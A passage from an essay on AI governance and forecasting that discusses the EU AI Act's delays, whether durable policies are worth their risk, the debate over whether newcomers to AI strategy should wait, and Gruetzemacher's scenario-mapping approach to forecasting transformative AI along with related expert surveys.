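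Another part of the Act has already proved less durable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal allowed a delay until as late as December 2027. It did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the general-purpose rules. The postponement looks like the steep discounting that Levin and colleagues describe in climate policy, but the Commission said the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. If that was the main reason, the delay was a correction to the timetable, and a law that ruled out such corrections would have been worse.

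### Durable policies and mistakes

Making a policy hard to undo is useful only if the policy is good. In his 2022 book, Head calls solutions to wicked problems "provisional and contingent" and, according to the published extracts, regards them as temporary political accommodations. Rittel and Webber likewise thought planners could only re-solve wicked problems, again and again. Yet they also said that every attempt counts and that the planner "has no right to be wrong". A planner who takes this seriously should expect to revise a policy, and should also expect a bad first version to do lasting harm.

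How durable a policy should be depends partly on how confident the planner is that it is right. For example, a permanent rule might be worth 10 if it is right and minus 10 if it is wrong. A flexible version might be worth only 7 if it is right, because opponents sometimes weaken it, but minus 2 if it is wrong, because officials can correct it. With a 90 per cent chance of being right, the permanent rule is worth 8 on average and the flexible one 6.1. With a 60 per cent chance, the permanent rule is worth 2 and the flexible one 3.4. On these made-up figures, the planner should choose the permanent rule only if the chance of being right is above about 73 per cent.

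Applied forward reasoning may therefore suit climate policy better than AI policy. Climate policymakers disagree about how fast to cut emissions and who should pay, but they largely agree that emissions must fall, so a policy that gets steadily stricter is probably moving in the right direction. The right direction for AI policy was much less clear in Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, competition and government regulation might be harmful, and that greater corporate concentration and invasive surveillance might help. These were tentative ideas to explore, but they show how hard it was to know which policies to entrench.

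One answer is to make some parts of a policy more durable than others. A law could make it hard to remove the duty to test powerful models but easy to change the tests. The AI Act does something similar with its adjustable threshold. But a regulator that can improve the tests can also make them too easy. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for changes and hear objections would help, and a dialogue map could record those reasons for the next revision.

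### Whether newcomers should wait

The same uncertainty led to a disagreement about careers. In June 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published Robert Wiblin's (2017) interview *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts*. Three months later, Flynn warned that most people who answered such calls, however talented, would struggle to contribute directly in the near term. Flynn had been the main recruiter at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for more than a year and was managing its AI strategy programme, but wrote in a personal capacity.

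Flynn believed the field lacked people who could do disentanglement research, which turns vague, interlocked questions into ones that others can study. *Disentanglement research*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Flynn with the term. Flynn's colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of working out the plausible ways AI might develop. AI might improve steadily or make a sudden leap, and a policy that helps in one case may not help in the other. A good classification of these scenarios would let other researchers test policies against each one. Flynn thought few people could do such work and that they were hard to identify in advance. Institutions also lacked the staff and managers to absorb many newcomers.

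Flynn worried that acting too early would set policy on a bad path, because it is hard to pass a law that does the opposite of one campaigners have just won, and easier to start an arms race than to stop it. Flynn saw only three or four recommendations as safe to make to governments: funding safety research, committing to use AI for the common good, avoiding arms races, and perhaps setting up joint international research projects. Flynn thought most other policy work should wait until the strategy was clearer. Meanwhile, people could build their skills and move into influential positions, so that they were ready to act at short notice.

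Gruetzemacher replied that this advice could be dangerous. Some people would ignore it and work on AGI strategy anyway, without guidance or proper peer review, and their mistakes could spread and lead to lock-in. Gruetzemacher uses "lock-in" for policies that are durable from the outset, which is not how Page defines it. The worry makes sense under either definition, but it depends on policymakers listening to people whom established researchers have left out, and Gruetzemacher gives no example of this.

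Both arguments rest on path dependency, and Flynn and Gruetzemacher agreed more than the reply suggests. Flynn told readers that they were wanted in the field and should stay involved. Flynn also encouraged readers who doubted their ability to choose a tangled question, try to make progress on it, and send in the result if it went well. Their practical disagreement was about how much support newcomers should get, since supporting them takes time from experienced researchers, who Flynn thought were already too few.

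A reply to Flynn's post had used the idea of wicked problems to argue for earlier action that same September, some months before Gruetzemacher's paper appeared. The commenter thought AI strategy was full of wicked problems, so confidence in most recommendations would stay fairly low however long researchers waited. Meanwhile, people who cared less about rigour and human welfare would gain influence. China had just published a national AI plan, and think tanks in Washington were starting to hire AI specialists. If AI strategists held back, governments would still make policy, but less thoughtfully. The commenter also wanted to make reversible mistakes early, while they would do less harm, but admitted that it was hard to know which mistakes were reversible and suggested studying path dependency in policymaking.

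Other readers raised related doubts. One warned that people might never be completely certain about the right way forward. Another proposed starting with small steps and learning from the results. A third thought that outsiders reasoning from first principles would misunderstand governments and companies, and that people should learn from the inside how these institutions work. This suggestion is compatible with Flynn's career advice, since a junior official can learn how a ministry works before anyone knows what it should do about AGI.

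The EU passed the AI Act while researchers were still arguing about basic questions of AI strategy, which supports the commenter's prediction that governments would not wait. This does not show whether earlier advice from AI strategists would have improved the law. Flynn's post now has the label "No longer endorsed", with no reason beside it.

Career advice has also changed. Flynn recommended Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. 80,000 Hours now marks that guide as probably outdated and directs readers to a newer one. In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* (2024), Brundage wrote that people were asking for advice about AI policy careers several times a week. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), urged the effective altruism movement to take on neglected questions such as the welfare and character of AI systems and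 the concentration of human power. Many of these questions are still loosely defined, so disentanglement research probably remains useful. But MacAskill's call for more people to work on them is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people should wait for a few specialists to finish that research.

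## Later use of the idea in forecasting and in AI governance research

Flynn's example of disentanglement research was working out how AI might develop, and Gruetzemacher spent the next few years on much the same task. In the 2018 paper, he stressed uncertainty about when new technologies would arrive, but his main remedy was organised dialogue. He explicitly called for combining several forecasting methods in later papers.

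In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019, later revised), Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge explain that new techniques combine futures methods because of "the entangled nature of the wicked problems" facing the development of safe and beneficial AI. They cite a 2018 work for the problem and a 2019 work for the techniques, both listed under "Author", a placeholder that hides writers' names from reviewers. These are evidently Gruetzemacher's conference paper and the forecasting framework that followed it.

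The argument takes up one sentence, which omits the word "super" and does not explain why entangled problems need more than one method. One reason is that a survey can estimate when a single technology will arrive, but if that technology affects how others develop, a planner also needs to know how their arrival dates depend on one another. Scenarios describe these links but usually give no probabilities for them.

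### From AGI to transformative AI

In the same paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term "transformative AI" to "AGI", the subject of class 1 in the 2018 ranking, because a system might change society profoundly without matching human intelligence. They distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most areas, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would have effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available.

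These levels make the boundary around class 1 less clear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that many separate AI services could together cause radical change, so a planner who watches only for AGI might miss it. They also give swarms of armed drones as an example of narrowly transformative AI. In the 2018 paper, military AI mattered largely because of its effect on AGI, but in this later account it could do permanent damage without AGI.

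A footnote leaves racial and gender bias in AI systems out of the scheme, on the grounds that society can reverse it to a significant degree. This is a better reason than the one in the 2018 paper, which set aside algorithmic accountability because its stakes were smaller. Some of the harm can't be reversed, however, such as the years people spend in prison because of a biased system.

### A map of linked forecasts

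The combined method appears in Gruetzemacher (2019), *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, which cites the 2018 paper. The method's inputs include surveys, interviews, statistical forecasts, bibliometrics and Delphi studies. Bibliometrics uses publication records to see which research fields are growing. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

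Gruetzemacher calls the methods that combine such material "scenario mapping." They link many possible developments in a directed graph, with arrows from each development to those it affects. Some of these methods already existed. Scenario network mapping can handle 30 to 50 scenarios, but it needs 15 to 20 experts and produces no numbers. Fuzzy cognitive maps produce numbers, but Gruetzemacher thought the numbers had limited value.

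Gruetzemacher proposed judgmental distillation mapping, in which experts weigh various forecasts and distil them into one map of 6 to 30 scenarios, with probabilities for when each development will happen. Planners can use the map to prepare, and forecasters can use it to choose questions for the next round.

A small map shows how this could work. All the probabilities in it are invented.

| Development | Chance that it happens |
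|---|---|
| AI agents can finish month-long software projects half the time by the end of 2028 | 80% |
| AI does most of the work of AI research by the end of 2030 | 50% if agents can finish the projects, 10% if not |
| Robots can do most warehouse and household tasks by the end of 2032 | 60% if AI does most AI research, 30% if not |
| AI can do 90% of the tasks people are paid for by the end of 2035 | 70% if both the research and robot developments happen, 20% if only one does, 5% if neither does |

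The figure in the first row could start from a statistical trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how the evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR estimated it at nearly five hours for one leading model in December 2025. Five more doublings at that rate would bring it to roughly 160 hours, about a month's work, in late 2028. Experts could then raise the probability because progress seemed to be speeding up, or lower it because real projects are messier than tests.

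The chance that AI does most AI research by 2030 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 per cent. Continuing the calculation through the map gives the last development a chance of about 27 per cent. That chance rises to 50 per cent if AI does most AI research by 2030, and falls to just under 10 per cent if it doesn't. Success with month-long projects would raise the chance only to about 30 per cent, though failure would cut it to 14 per cent. A labour ministry might therefore make automated AI research its signal to expand unemployment insurance, a choice it could not have worked out from four separate forecasts.

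The numbers in a larger map would be harder to get. If three earlier developments affect a later one, experts must consider eight combinations of what did and did not happen. Thirty developments of this kind would require 240 judgements. Experts can simplify by ignoring some links, but they may leave out important ones. Gruetzemacher acknowledged that the technique takes a lot of resources and needs a diverse group of experts.

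People may also react to the map. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts can attract money and talent, which may speed up development. A government might restrict automated research after seeing the consequences shown on the map, and the forecast would then be wrong partly because the government acted on it. Rittel and Webber's warning that nobody can list every solution to a wicked problem also applies, since a map contains only the developments and responses that someone has thought of.

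### What experts expected in 2018

A survey that Gruetzemacher ran with two Auburn colleagues was one possible input for such a map. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) cite the 2018 paper for the claim that AI's effects on society could alter later progress in complex ways. They conclude that forecasters should ask about nearer and more easily imagined stages as well as the distant goal of human-level AI. This is a practical use of entanglement, because an expert asked about 2070 has to guess how governments and researchers will respond to AI's effects before then.

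They approached people at random at three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague in the summer of 2018 and collected 406 email addresses. Of these people, 164 completed the survey. The questions were about "human tasks", meaning everything that people are paid to do, and about when AI could feasibly do a given share of them as well as a typical person. Some questions were about many narrow systems working collectively and others about a single broadly capable system. The median answers, in years from 2018, were:

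| What AI could do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, with narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, with narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, with one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, with narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, with one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent also thought that AI could already do 21.5 per cent of tasks, and that this would rise to 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but there is no agreed way to check the forecast, because AI may be able to do a task long before employers hand it over. People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 per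 cent faster.

The forecast about computing power is easier to check, and it was much too optimistic. The survey showed respondents a chart in which the computation used to train leading systems doubled every 3.5 months, or grew almost elevenfold a year. Their combined forecast gave this trend more than a 75 per cent chance of lasting another ten years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the actual growth since 2010 has been about fourfold to sixfold a year. Over five years, the charted trend would multiply computation by about 145,000, while the actual rate would multiply it by between 1,000 and 8,000.

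The 2018 respondents may have been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Their median date for one system able to do 99 per cent of tasks was about 2068. In a larger series of surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, though the questions differ too much for a close comparison. Experts also disagree widely about specific achievements. In a 2025 survey also covered by the review, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81 per cent.

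The answers also depended on who was surveyed. People at the Prague conference, which was devoted to human-level AI, expected every stage sooner than those in Stockholm and were more confident. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent to at least one near-term event, such as the arrival of certain self-driving cars. These results are a good reason to check surveys against other evidence. But adding a second method may not help, since extrapolating the computation trend would have repeated the experts' mistake.

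### How far the combination of methods has come

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and three colleagues used a Delphi study to ask 15 experts what the field should work on next. Twelve of the experts rated questions and methods from 1 to 5. Hybrid methods, which combine statistics with human judgement, received the highest average importance rating of any method, 4.52, though only six people rated them. Scenario analysis, a main ingredient of the 2019 framework, scored slightly below average at 3.59.

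The experts rated how to validate forecasts as the most important question, with an average score of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers. The agenda therefore recommended testing combined approaches, including Gruetzemacher's own framework, because these had "yet to be demonstrated in practice". It also proposed smaller experiments, such as a Delphi study in which doctoral students in AI would answer the same questions used on the forecasting website Metaculus, so that researchers could compare the two methods.

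Six years later, Sarma and colleagues found a much busier field with many of the same weaknesses. Language models drafted most of their review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. Forecasters had begun to combine some of these methods. GATE, for instance, links forecasts of AI's abilities to a model of how automation affects the economy. But small teams still build the most influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results.

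The review treats the shift of several methods towards earlier dates for AGI as a strong signal. It also warns that forecasters belong to the same social networks and can make the same mistakes. This limits the case for combining methods. If a survey and a prediction market both reflect what people have read about the same computing trend, their agreement adds little evidence. A combined forecast would need to record where each estimate came from. The 2019 map could do this only if the people drawing it kept track of the sources.

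Some of the review's advice is close to Gruetzemacher's. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different policies, and to combine forecasting with scenario planning. If AGI could arrive within a few years, they suggest using a portfolio of statistical models that human analysts adjust. Their reference lists contain nothing by Gruetzemacher, so they probably didn't get these ideas from him. The need to act before experts agree justifies using several methods, whether or not anyone calls the problem wicked.

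*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which Gruetzemacher wrote with Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. It reports that races were destabilising and that players' international agreements were hard to maintain. Games suit entangled problems because the players respond to one another, which a map can only approximate. They do not provide reliable probabilities, though, and players with nothing at stake may behave differently from governments. The experts in the 2020 study had rated the importance of simulation and role-play games at 2.91 on average, the second-lowest score of any method.

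### Other researchers and the wicked-problem idea

The 2018 paper's direct influence is clearest in Gruetzemacher's own work, where it helped justify the survey and the forecasting framework. Other writers have described AI governance in similar terms, but they could have reached that view by reading Rittel and Webber rather than the 2018 paper.

Doker, a researcher at the European University Institute in Italy, seems to have reached the idea independently of Gruetzemacher in *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (2025). Doker applies Rittel and Webber's ten properties to AGI one by one, and says that the existing literature "has yet to apply wicked problems theory to AGI". Taken broadly, this is wrong, because Gruetzemacher had applied the theory to AGI seven years earlier, and the commenter on Flynn's post had applied it to AI strategy before that. A narrower version of the claim is more defensible,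 because Gruetzemacher's case for AGI rested on the four qualities, not on a full examination of the ten properties. Either way, it would be an odd claim from someone building on the 2018 paper.

Doker's treatment of the first property, the lack of a definitive formulation, shows both the method's appeal and a weakness. Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is, and Doker argues that this makes AGI hard to define in law. But difficulty defining a term does not make a problem wicked. Legislators can choose a workable definition, as the EU did when it set a computation threshold for powerful models, and still disagree about what to do. Doker is more convincing in observing that people who see AGI as an engineering problem will look for better computation, while those who see it as an ethical problem will try to align its behaviour with human values.

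Doker recommends adaptive governance, in which regulators keep revising their rules as they learn more, and thinks regulators should start gaining experience before AGI arrives. This agrees with Gruetzemacher's view that waiting is dangerous, but it fits less well with applied forward reasoning, which favors policies that are hard to reverse.

In *Solving for X?* (2021), Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas argued that AI governance concentrates on solving problems people have already defined, and also needs to look for problems nobody has yet identified. Their argument resembles both disentanglement research and Gruetzemacher's concern with hidden links between problems, but the resemblance alone is not evidence of influence. Their proposal also addresses a gap in scenario mapping, because experts can estimate the chance of a development only after someone has thought to include it in the map.
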